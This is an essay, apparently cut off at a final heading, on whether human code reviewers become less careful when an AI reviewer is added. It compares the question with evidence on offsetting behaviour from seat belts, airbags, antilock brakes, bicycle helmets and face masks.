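# Do Human Reviewers Relax When an AI Reviewer Is Added?

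## The question and the terms it needs

In code review, programmers check one another's changes before those changes become part of a product. Many software teams have added an AI reviewer, an automated system that examines work and reports problems in it alongside a human reviewer. Hospitals, factories and tennis tournaments have added similar systems to their own checking. The people already checking the work may respond by looking less carefully, looking more carefully, shifting their attention elsewhere, or no longer checking some of it.

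A developer opens a colleague's pull request on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. A pull request is a proposed code change that others review before the project merges it. Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, has already examined this one and may have left five comments on particular lines, or none. GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that 71% of Copilot's reviews had comments and 29% had none, and that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on the site. Either way, the developer has other work waiting and still has to decide how closely to read the code.

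According to GitHub, a reviewer can leave a general comment, request changes, or approve, and an approval signals that the change is ready to merge. Administrators can require approvals before merging, so the developer's approval may be the last check. Copilot usually finishes its own review in under 30 seconds, and GitHub says that by default the review counts only as a comment. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators may let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. It also announced that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, so the developer has a judgment to rely on even when Copilot leaves no comments.

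The first question is whether adding an AI reviewer reduces human scrutiny, meaning how likely a human reviewer is to find a defect by their own examination. The second is how it changes net detection, meaning the share of all defects that the human and the AI reviewer catch between them. These questions need separate answers because human scrutiny can fall while net detection rises.

### Three arrangements

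It matters a good deal when the machine's findings reach the person.

In software, the AI most often reports before the human looks at the code. Copilot is fast enough that this is the usual order on GitHub even where nobody planned it. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and several expected this order to become standard, with the AI handling routine faults and people judging the design. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those asked about AI review strategies, 69% had used a review step before the human one or seen others use it.

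A human reviewer can also consult the AI while reading the code. In the same survey, 79% of those asked about their own use had used AI to understand a pull request and guide their review, and 46% had generated comments with it and posted some of them. Reviewers who work this way choose when to see the AI's opinion and can form their own view of the code first.

The AI can also check the human's finished verdict, as electronic line-calling does when a tennis player challenges an umpire's call. The umpire decides before the AI's output exists and so cannot copy it. Any change in the umpire's conduct has to come from knowing that a check may follow. That knowledge could make the umpire less careful, because someone will catch a mistake, or more careful, because someone will see it.

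Hiding the first checker's findings from the second may not solve the problem. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes an experiment in which two people inspected the same items in turn and the second could not see the first one's results. The researchers still predicted that both inspectors would put in less effort, because each one's contribution was redundant and hard to evaluate separately.

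### AI as reviewer and AI as author

Much current research on AI and code review is about a different situation, in which a person reviews code written by an AI. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and if the agents improved, the extra approvals may have been deserved.

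Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found what they describe as the opposite trend. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Both findings can hold because Yu and colleagues measured what happened inside reviews, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review took place. People could well be reviewing more of the agents' work while scrutinising each piece less.

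Neither result shows how people behave when an AI joins them as a checker. Doubting an author gives a reviewer reason to look harder, while having a reliable fellow checker gives them some reason to look less hard. Dorner and colleagues distinguish the two roles by putting author and reviewer on separate scales, each running from human to language model, which gives four combinations. One of their respondents doubted that the fully automated combination would work, since an AI might not catch its own mistakes.

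Teams tend to adopt AI authoring and AI review together, which makes it harder to study either one. AI authoring produces more code to review, and the extra code pushes teams towards AI review. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, and their interviews suggest that the volume drove the adoption. A simple comparison of reviewers before and after an AI reviewer is added is therefore likely to pick up the effects of the extra code as well.

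### What "relaxing" can mean

The everyday word covers at least four changes that a researcher can observe separately.

Relaxing most plainly means less effort per item: fewer minutes, fewer lines opened, fewer comments written. These measures are easier to collect than to interpret. In an experiment on inspecting circuit boards, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023, *Lean back or lean in?*) found that people inspected nearly the whole board and took their time whether or not a robot had gone first, yet those with the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. They seem to have kept searching the board while paying less attention. Software poses a further problem, Agarwal and colleagues point out, because bot comments inflate the apparent effort on a pull request unless researchers separate them from human ones.

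Reviewers' attention may also shift without decreasing. A reviewer can spend the usual half hour but use most of it on the lines that the machine flagged, which leaves less time for the others. Newman and colleagues report that 89% of respondents had checked whether AI comments on a pull request were valid, and 57% had used such comments to understand the change or guide their attention. Some shifts in attention are deliberate, though. Since AI-assisted authoring began, 71% said, their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

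A weaker sense of responsibility is harder to observe, so researchers mostly have to ask about it. Cymek and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I felt responsible for the task." Dorner and colleagues expect responsibility to blur when AI joins a review, because developers remain formally accountable while a tool does part of the judging. How responsible a reviewer feels may depend on who requested the AI review. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed avoided running AI review on other people's pull requests, because doing so would mean having to verify everything the AI reported.

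Finally, people may review fewer items. Review coverage is the share of submitted work that at least one human reviews, and it can fall even if the remaining reviewers are as careful as ever. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports review rates for open-source projects in AI research and development, again with AI as author. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for accounts that submit large numbers of pull requests by automation. Such figures depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the rate of independent review for agent-written code was above the human rate when they counted the developer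 who launched the agent as a reviewer, and below it when they counted that developer as the author.

### Four explanations

Offsetting behaviour is any change in conduct that cancels some or all of a safety measure's expected benefit. Researchers in different fields have explained it differently, and four of their terms recur in the cases below.

Risk compensation means people choose to take more risk because a protective measure makes them safer or makes them feel safer. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention drugs, traces the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars would trade some of the safety for more intense driving. A developer who thinks "Copilot has been over this, so I can get back to my own work" is making the same kind of trade. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes a more specific psychological hypothesis,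 risk homeostasis, which holds that people try to keep perceived risk at a preferred level and take more risk whenever it drops below that level.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Reviewers who relax for this reason have let their attention lapse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three elements on which definitions generally agree: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and failures follow. Checking a very reliable machine only occasionally may be sensible, and it counts as complacency only if the checks are too rare for the machine's error rate. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), ties complacency to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A developer with a queue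 of pull requests fits that description fairly well.

Automation bias means deferring to a machine by following its output, or its silence, in place of one's own examination. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An omission error occurs when someone overlooks a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and a commission error when someone wrongly follows the machine's recommendation. A Copilot review with no comments can lead to an omission error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions evidence from medicine that the effect is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. It is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's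 Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. People loaf because they share responsibility for the task. In Cymek and colleagues' summary, loafing among human coworkers is worst when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a coworker performs well, and when the contributions are redundant. Checking work that a good first checker has already covered meets most of these conditions. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* found that people with a general tendency to loaf also reduced their effort when they worked with a software assistant.

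A developer who approves a change after forty seconds fits all four accounts, so we cannot tell from the behaviour alone which one applies. Each account suggests a different remedy. If the developer is making a choice, accurate figures on what the AI reviewer misses should change it. If the developer's attention has lapsed, fewer competing tasks should help. Deference should weaken if the developer has to record a judgement before seeing the AI reviewer's report, and loafing should weaken if someone later scores each reviewer's own finds. In real settings, several of these causes probably act together. Parasuraman and Manzey observed that researchers had typically treated complacency and bias as separate topics, and proposed a single attention-based model of both.

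### Why less effort need not mean worse results

Suppose a team plants 100 seeded defects in its code. Seeded defects are known faults added on purpose to measure detection. Reviewers with no AI find 60 of them, an unaided detection rate of 60%. The team then adds an AI reviewer, which finds 70. The humans become less careful and find 12 of the remaining 30. Their residual detection rate, the share of the AI reviewer's misses that they find, is 40%. Net detection, the AI's finds plus the human finds among what it missed, still rises from 60 to 82.

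The fall from 60% to 40% does not measure how much the reviewers relaxed, because the 30 defects that the AI missed may be hard for everyone. Some of the fall may therefore come from overlap, the extent to which the human and AI reviewers find the same defects, whatever the human's effort. Measuring the relaxation requires knowing how many of those same 30 the reviewers would have found on their own. If they would have found 15, they missed three defects by relaxing, far fewer than the 22 more caught overall. If a weak AI reviewer finds only 10 defects and the humans then find 45 of the other 90, the pair catches 55, fewer than the 60 the humans used to catch alone.

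*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both effects in an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to possible errors. When the software was right, prescribing errors fell by 58.8%. When it failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group working without it. Whether such software helps on balance depends on how often it misses an error.

Asking reviewers will not settle the question either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. In the same survey, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, which could be true even if the worry is justified.

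Net detection also leaves out some of the purposes of code review. Newman and colleagues list knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code among its goals, and an AI reviewer could catch every bug without a second person understanding the change. For this reason, one of their interviewees was reluctant to let a review agent run unattended, describing code review as "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product."

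## Seat belts, airbags and antilock brakes

Economists have argued about offsetting behaviour in cars for more than fifty years. Lester Lave and Warren Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers of safer cars might drive faster. In 1975 Sam Peltzman built a model of this idea, tested it on American road deaths, and concluded that drivers had cancelled virtually all the benefit of the safety rules of the 1960s. Many later researchers have found a smaller response, and some have found none distinguishable from chance.

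Researchers face the same difficulty in studying seat belts and AI reviewers. People may change what they do once they have the new protection, and accident figures show only the combined effect of the protection and the change. The two cases are otherwise quite different. A seat belt does none of the driving, while an AI reviewer does some of the reviewing. Drivers who grow careless also risk their own lives, whereas a careless code reviewer mostly harms other people.

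### Peltzman's model

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes how Peltzman expected drivers to respond. Drivers want to stay alive, but they also want what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity raises the chance of death, so they choose the level beyond which any more would not be worth the added risk.

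Some invented numbers illustrate how a safety device affects this choice. Suppose that in an old car each unit of intensity adds 2 deaths per 100 million trips, and a driver chooses 50 units, for a risk of 100. A new device halves the danger of each unit. If the driver doesn't change how they drive, the risk falls to 50, as an engineer would forecast. But the driver may now choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a thing when its price falls. At 60 units the risk would be 60, still far below the original, and at 100 units it would be 100 again.

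Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, write the idea as an equation. A driver picks a speed, and decides whether to buy an airbag, so as to maximise

expected utility = Y + V(s) − Pr(accident) × L − p

where Y is income, V(s) is the value of driving at speed s, L is the cost of an injury and p is the price of the airbag, if the driver buys one. The airbag shrinks the expected loss at any given speed. The driver then speeds up until the value of the next bit of speed again equals the extra loss it brings. Someone who gains little from arriving sooner will keep most of the added safety. Someone who gains a lot may keep none of it, and could even end up in more danger than before. The model therefore predicts the direction of the response but not its size, which only data can settle.

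The theory also predicts that if drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. In the invented example, the driver who goes from 50 units to 60 is more dangerous to pedestrians, and a padded instrument panel does not protect them. In most later tests of the theory, researchers look for this rise in deaths.

### The 1975 finding and its first critics

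Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972, both year by year and in cross-section. He used the years before regulation to estimate how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young people, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the new rules. The actual rate was no lower than this projection. The burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit" from the regulation, and that they found the offsetting response when they looked further.

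This method depends entirely on the projection. If the projection is too low, it hides a real benefit, and reckless driving seems to have cancelled that benefit out. In the abstract of *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the separately published version of his study, Peltzman is fairly guarded, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking."

The first critics questioned Peltzman's data. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Peltzman had concluded from trends in published fatality figures and economic variables that deaths outside the car cancelled this gain. Such trends do not show whether the car involved in a particular death had the equipment.

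Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used Peltzman's general approach but got a different result. They extended the series to 1981, modelled occupants separately from pedestrians and cyclists, and, as Vrolix reports, added variables such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some offset in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too little to cancel the fall in occupant deaths. They wrote that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses." Two analyses of the same kind thus found a complete offset and a small one, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of years and control variables.

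Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, objected that both sides were testing drivers' behaviour only indirectly. More pedestrian deaths would fit the theory, but they could also have other explanations. Traynor turned to individual accident reports and concluded that aggressive driving and inattentive driving are both likely to increase as conditions become safer. The finding on inattention is more relevant to code review, because a reviewer is more likely to become inattentive than aggressive. However, accident reports leave out drivers who avoided an accident. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that this omission rules out any causal claim from such data, because people who crash differ from people who do not in temperament and judgment, which researchers cannot observe.

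### Putting a number on the response

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, proposed a way of comparing such results. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, starts from the change in safety that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, and relates it to the change that follows:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The feedback parameter f measures how people respond. Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 10%.

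| Drivers' response | f | Actual change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% fall |
| Partial offset | −0.4 | 6% fall |
| Full offset | −1 | No change |
| Reversal | −1.5 | 5% rise |
| Extra caution | 0.2 | 12% fall |

An experiment by Evans and a colleague, Robert Herman, gives a value for f directly. They asked drivers on private roads to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car, with their own car set to either strong or weak acceleration. The stronger setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin. They used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74.

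Painting pedestrian crossings may have increased the risk to pedestrians. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was about twice as high. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

The same formula works for code review. In the earlier example of 100 seeded defects, net detection would have risen from 60 to 85 if the human reviewers had stayed as careful as they were without the AI reviewer. It rose only to 82, a gain of 22 defects instead of the expected 25, so f is −0.12.

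Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has established one. He preferred "human behavior feedback", which covers responses in either direction.

### A fixed target for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman's. In his theory, risk homeostasis, people keep the risk they feel at a target level, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A safer car or road does not change the target, so in the long run drivers take more risk until the safety gain is gone. In Evans's terms, f is −1 for every measure that does not change the target. Wilde thought some measures could change it, such as rewards for accident-free driving.

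Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately dropped sharply, and according to Vrolix they returned to their earlier levels over about a year. Wilde's explanation is that drivers felt in danger and took great care until they got used to the change.

Peltzman found a full offset in one set of data, but his theory did not require one and was also compatible with an offset of 10% or 50%. Evidence of lasting improvement is a bigger problem for Wilde's theory, and Evans thought there was plenty of it. Deaths per unit of distance in the United States were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. In more recent figures, they were over 800% higher on one class of rural road than on urban interstate highways. A defender of Wilde's theory can reply that drivers in 1921 felt no less safe than drivers today. Evans conceded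 that this was not impossible, though he eventually compared the continuing debate to one about whether the earth is flat. Nobody has found a good way to measure the target level of risk separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

That leaves the weaker claim, that people give back some of the gain, and the question of how much.

### Seat-belt laws

Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983. Vrolix summarises an analysis for Parliament by Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, which found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. This pattern fits Peltzman's theory. But the evidence comes from one law introduced on one date, so anything else that made the roads worse for cyclists around then could have produced the same figures. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the cause.

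American states passed their seat belt laws in different years, which allows a better comparison. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, controlling for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes in each year. They also had data on how many people wore belts. People may be more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, which had affected earlier work, Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

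Cohen and Einav found that higher seat belt use reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They reproduced some earlier findings of offsetting behaviour, but the effect on people outside cars became statistically insignificant once they accounted for the reasons people wear seat belts.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the estimates and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The main analyses again found no effect on deaths outside the car. Those deaths rose in some alternative analyses, including three of the four that gave larger states more weight and looked at states that had tightened an existing law. These results are probably too inconsistent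 to count as a finding, but they are a reason not to treat the response as exactly zero. A small effect would be easy to miss because there are only about 5,000 deaths a year outside cars, against 35,000 inside them.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, where the federal government expected 5,536. Taken at face value, this result points the other way, with f between about −0.73 and −0.46, but the shortfall can occur without drivers changing how they drive. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, so the most dangerous drivers may be the last to buckle up, and a forecast that treats new wearers as average drivers will be too high. Evans allowed for this in his review of the belt evidence and put f between −0.1 and 0.2.

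Maheshri and Winston point out a larger gap between estimates. Crash tests and studies of people in accidents suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. They attribute the difference to bias in studies that look only at crashes and ignore changes in behaviour. That may be partly right, but the figures also measure different things. The higher figures are for the reduction in a person's chance of dying in a given crash, while the lower one depends on how many people start wearing a belt because of a law.

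A few researchers have tested whether people drive differently when they wear a seat belt. In a go-kart experiment by Frederick Streff and Scott Geller, which Vrolix describes, people who started without a belt drove significantly faster once they put one on. Wiel Janssen studied drivers on a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, and found that people who did not normally wear a belt sped up when he made them wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow the car in front closely. These studies show that some people change how they drive, but not whether the change leads to more deaths. Evans also cites a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no systematic difference to speed.

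### Who chooses the safer car

A belt law applies to everyone in a state, but in the early 1990s people could choose whether to buy a car with an airbag. Airbags will therefore look more effective than they are if careful drivers choose them, and less effective if reckless drivers do. When airbags became standard on 21 car models, insurance claims for injuries rose relative to other cars on 16 of them. Economists first read this as evidence of more aggressive driving. David Harless and George Hoffer later questioned this, partly because the figures included rental cars, where the mix of drivers had changed more than the drivers' behaviour.

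Winston and colleagues tried to separate the choice of car from its effects. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking. The researchers modelled the purchases and the accidents together. To identify the effect of the purchase, they used insurance discounts and earlier ownership of similar cars, which they assumed affect what people buy but not how they drive.

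Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

The estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. Winston and colleagues estimated that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury or worse by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 70% fall to a 30% rise. The sample contained only 16 accidents of that severity. They compare their 20% with an engineering forecast of up to 40% and infer a considerable offset, but elsewhere in the paper they give the forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Their estimate matches the forecast for injuries, which implies no offset. They acknowledge in a footnote that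 they cannot rule out either a partial or a complete offset. Two of them, Maheshri and Winston, have since written that drivers' temperament contaminates nearly all the variables that researchers might use to deal with the problem of choice in driver-level studies.

Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm avoided this problem in a 1980s study of Munich taxis, which Evans describes. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes. Test-track experiments had shown that the brakes shortened stopping distances, and a separate forecast was that they would likely reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15%. In the taxis, some types of crash became less common and others more common, and the total did not change. Drivers with antilock brakes seem to have reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified.

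This is the best evidence of a large offset in cars. Measured by the number of crashes, f was about −1. But the added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concluded that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than engineers had expected. Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars, so they may learn what new brakes can do faster than most people would.

### Cars that warn the driver

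The most recent of these studies, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023), examined three systems that are closer to an AI reviewer, because they monitor the road alongside the driver and report problems. One warns of drifting out of the lane, one of getting too close to the car in front, and one of nearby pedestrians and cyclists. The data covered 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models in Israel, and the 132,901 speeding tickets their drivers received in 2018.

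Car models with a warning system had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, depending on the system, after adjustment for the number of cars on the road, distance travelled and car category. Vertlib and colleagues then added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of a general tendency to break rules. The systems by themselves were no longer associated with speeding, but the association reappeared and grew stronger among models with more parking tickets. Vertlib and colleagues interpret this to mean that only drivers already prone to violations respond to the systems by speeding more.

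The data cannot confirm this possibility. Both kinds of ticket are recorded by car model, not by driver, so nobody knows whether the drivers who parked illegally were also the ones who sped. The analysis also has no information on drivers' age or income, and people who like driving fast may prefer cars with warning systems. Speeding tickets don't measure crashes either, and a driver could speed more and still crash less if the warnings were good enough. In a study of American cars, Maheshri, Winston and a colleague compared otherwise identical vehicles whose trim levels received driver assistance at different times. They report that even modest automation can reduce accidents and deaths.

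### Which devices change behaviour

Across dozens of such cases, Evans noticed that drivers respond most to changes they can feel. Better brakes, tyres and headlights affect driving from moment to moment, and drivers use some of the improvement to go faster or to relax. They respond little, if at all, to equipment that matters only in a crash, such as seat belts, perhaps because a fatal crash seems too remote to influence everyday driving. Evans knew of no measurable response to devices that drivers were unaware of, such as a reinforcing beam inside a door.

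James Hedlund, whose work Vrolix summarises, added two conditions, that people have some motive to change their behaviour and enough freedom to do it. A developer with an AI reviewer seems to meet all of these conditions. The AI's review is visible on the pull request and changes the task itself, the developer has other work waiting, and usually nobody checks how closely they read the code. By these criteria, antilock brakes are a better guide than seat belts to what reviewers might do, although such a resemblance is weak evidence.

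### Arriving sooner

The economist David Henderson attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results. Writing on Econlib, he recalls objecting that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. Peltzman was asking whether the regulations had reduced deaths and injuries as intended, not weighing their costs and benefits. Winston and colleagues make a similar point about airbags and antilock brakes. If drivers used the added safety to travel faster, they gained something they wanted, even if the regulators had not intended it.

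How much they gained is less clear. Evans doubted that ordinary drivers care so much about seconds, because he had watched people wait for slow lifts and stroll to their cars after work. He also mentioned an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around to keep cool.

A driver who goes faster saves time, but a pedestrian may bear part of the added risk. Similarly, a developer who cuts a review short saves time, but the people who use the software run into any bugs the review missed.

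## Helmets, masks, vaccines and HIV prevention drugs

Almost every new way of preventing injury or disease has raised worries about offsetting behaviour. *Give PrEP a chance* gives as examples the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment, needle exchanges and the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. A few experiments have found that people take more risks when they have protection, and at least one attracted wide press coverage. But systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, mostly find little or no effect.

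### A helmet in the laboratory

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned each person to wear the eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The eye tracking was a pretence, and nobody described the helmet as safety equipment.

Participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned them fictional currency. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, wiping out the winnings for that round. In rounds where the balloon survived, helmet wearers averaged 40.4 presses and cap wearers 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, 23.2 against 18.8 out of 40. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

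Wearing a helmet did not make the cartoon balloon task any safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that it made people bolder in general by bringing the idea of safety to mind without their noticing. If that is right, an AI reviewer might make a developer less careful even about problems the AI does not check for.

Radun and Lajunen's *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* gives several reasons to doubt the study. The experimenters knew its purpose and spent some time adjusting the headgear, so they could have conveyed their expectations to participants. The study's report does not describe how they recruited participants, who may have been students aware of the laboratory's well-publicised helmet research. The larger of the two effects was on the questionnaire, which is meant to measure a personality trait.

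Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble paying 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout, such as 6 cents or 5. Helmet wearers did not take more risks overall, and their sensation-seeking scores were almost the same as the control group's. But they chose the riskier gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was. When the alternative was safest, they took the risk 49% of the time, against 26% in the control group. They also had a weaker brain signal that researchers associate with cognitive control, the ability to guide behaviour by goals.

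Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the helmet made people less sensitive to differences in risk. That would be relevant to code review, where the worry is more about inattention than boldness. However, the strength of the brain signal did not predict how often a person took the risky gamble, and each group had only 20 people. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that average winnings in the balloon game are highest at 64 presses, so Gamble and Walker's helmet wearers were closer to the best strategy than the cap wearers.

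### Helmets on the road

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2018). They judged that 18 gave no support to risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from Walker's laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker cycled with and without a helmet and found that passing drivers left him less room when he wore one. That study measured the drivers' behaviour rather than the wearer's.

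Ten of the 23 studies found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. All ten relied on surveys or crash records, so they may only show that careful people tend to wear helmets. In one study, children who cycled without helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale covering alcohol, tobacco, skipping school and bullying, a difference that the lack of a helmet is unlikely to have caused.

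The count is much closer among the seven experiments, and it depends on how one classifies two of them. In Oslo, 35 cyclists rode 0.4 kilometres downhill with and without a helmet. Those who used their own helmets rode more slowly without them, while people unused to helmets rode at about the same speed either way. A second Oslo experiment, with 27 cyclists, had a similar result. The researchers who ran both experiments saw them as evidence for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted them as unsupportive, because slowing down without a helmet does not prove that putting one on makes a person speed up. Going by the original researchers' conclusions, four of the seven experiments support risk compensation.

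Esmaeilikia and colleagues are right that these are different claims. The best test of the second is another Norwegian experiment, a randomised crossover trial in which the same people rode with and without a helmet. People who did not routinely wear helmets rode no faster with one, even after a period of getting used to it. The Norwegian results suggest that regular wearers take more care when they ride without a helmet, but that new wearers do not become reckless when they start using one. Similarly, a company that switches off its AI reviewer for a week might see unusually careful reviewing, which would not show how carefully people reviewed before they had it.

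### Masks

In July 2020, when more than 160 countries required or recommended face coverings, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau argued that the idea of risk compensation was doing harm by delaying useful measures (*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*). They cited recent reviews of helmets, male circumcision, HIV prevention drugs and HPV vaccination, none of which had found evidence of risk compensation. They also found six randomised trials of masks that recorded hand washing. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them, and in two, the people given masks reported washing their hands more.

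Those six trials are weaker evidence than they seem. They were designed to measure infections, not compensation. In three of them, the groups given masks also got soap or sanitiser and instructions for using it, which could easily have hidden a fall in hand washing. None of the six measured whether people kept their distance from one another.

A rapid review from Maastricht University, *Risk compensation in times of COVID-19* (2024), responded by examining 19 papers on how people behave when they wear masks. It called the evidence inconclusive and objected to the claim that risk compensation does not exist. Mantzari and colleagues had made a weaker claim, accepting that some individuals may compensate but seeing no compelling evidence that this matters for a population as a whole.

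*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), the largest review, covered 47 papers and found no consistent evidence that face coverings made people more or less likely to follow other protective behaviours. Results for physical distance depended heavily on the type of study. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask. In five of six field experiments, masks increased distance or made no significant difference.

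Most of the laboratory experiments asked people how far they would prefer to be from a figure on a screen or in virtual reality, where nobody could catch anything. In most of the field experiments, people faced a real risk of infection and did not know they were in a study, so the field results are probably a better guide to behaviour in a pandemic. Even the laboratory results may not show people relaxing. In one experiment, people stood about as far from a masked figure as they did when masks were not an issue, and further from an unmasked one, so they seem to have been avoiding bare faces. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* does report some compensation, but describes it as partial at best.

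The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. People wearing masks mostly touched their faces less. But ten studies compared how much people went out in places or periods with different mask rules, and when masks were compulsory, people went out more in five studies, the same amount in four and less in one. Going out more may be a sensible response to the protection that masks give.

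In one survey in the review, people who took more personal precautions also went out more often. The belief that one precaution can substitute for another helped to explain the link. People worry that developers will think about AI reviewers in much the same way, for example by treating Copilot's review as a substitute for reading the code.

### Vaccinated people in France

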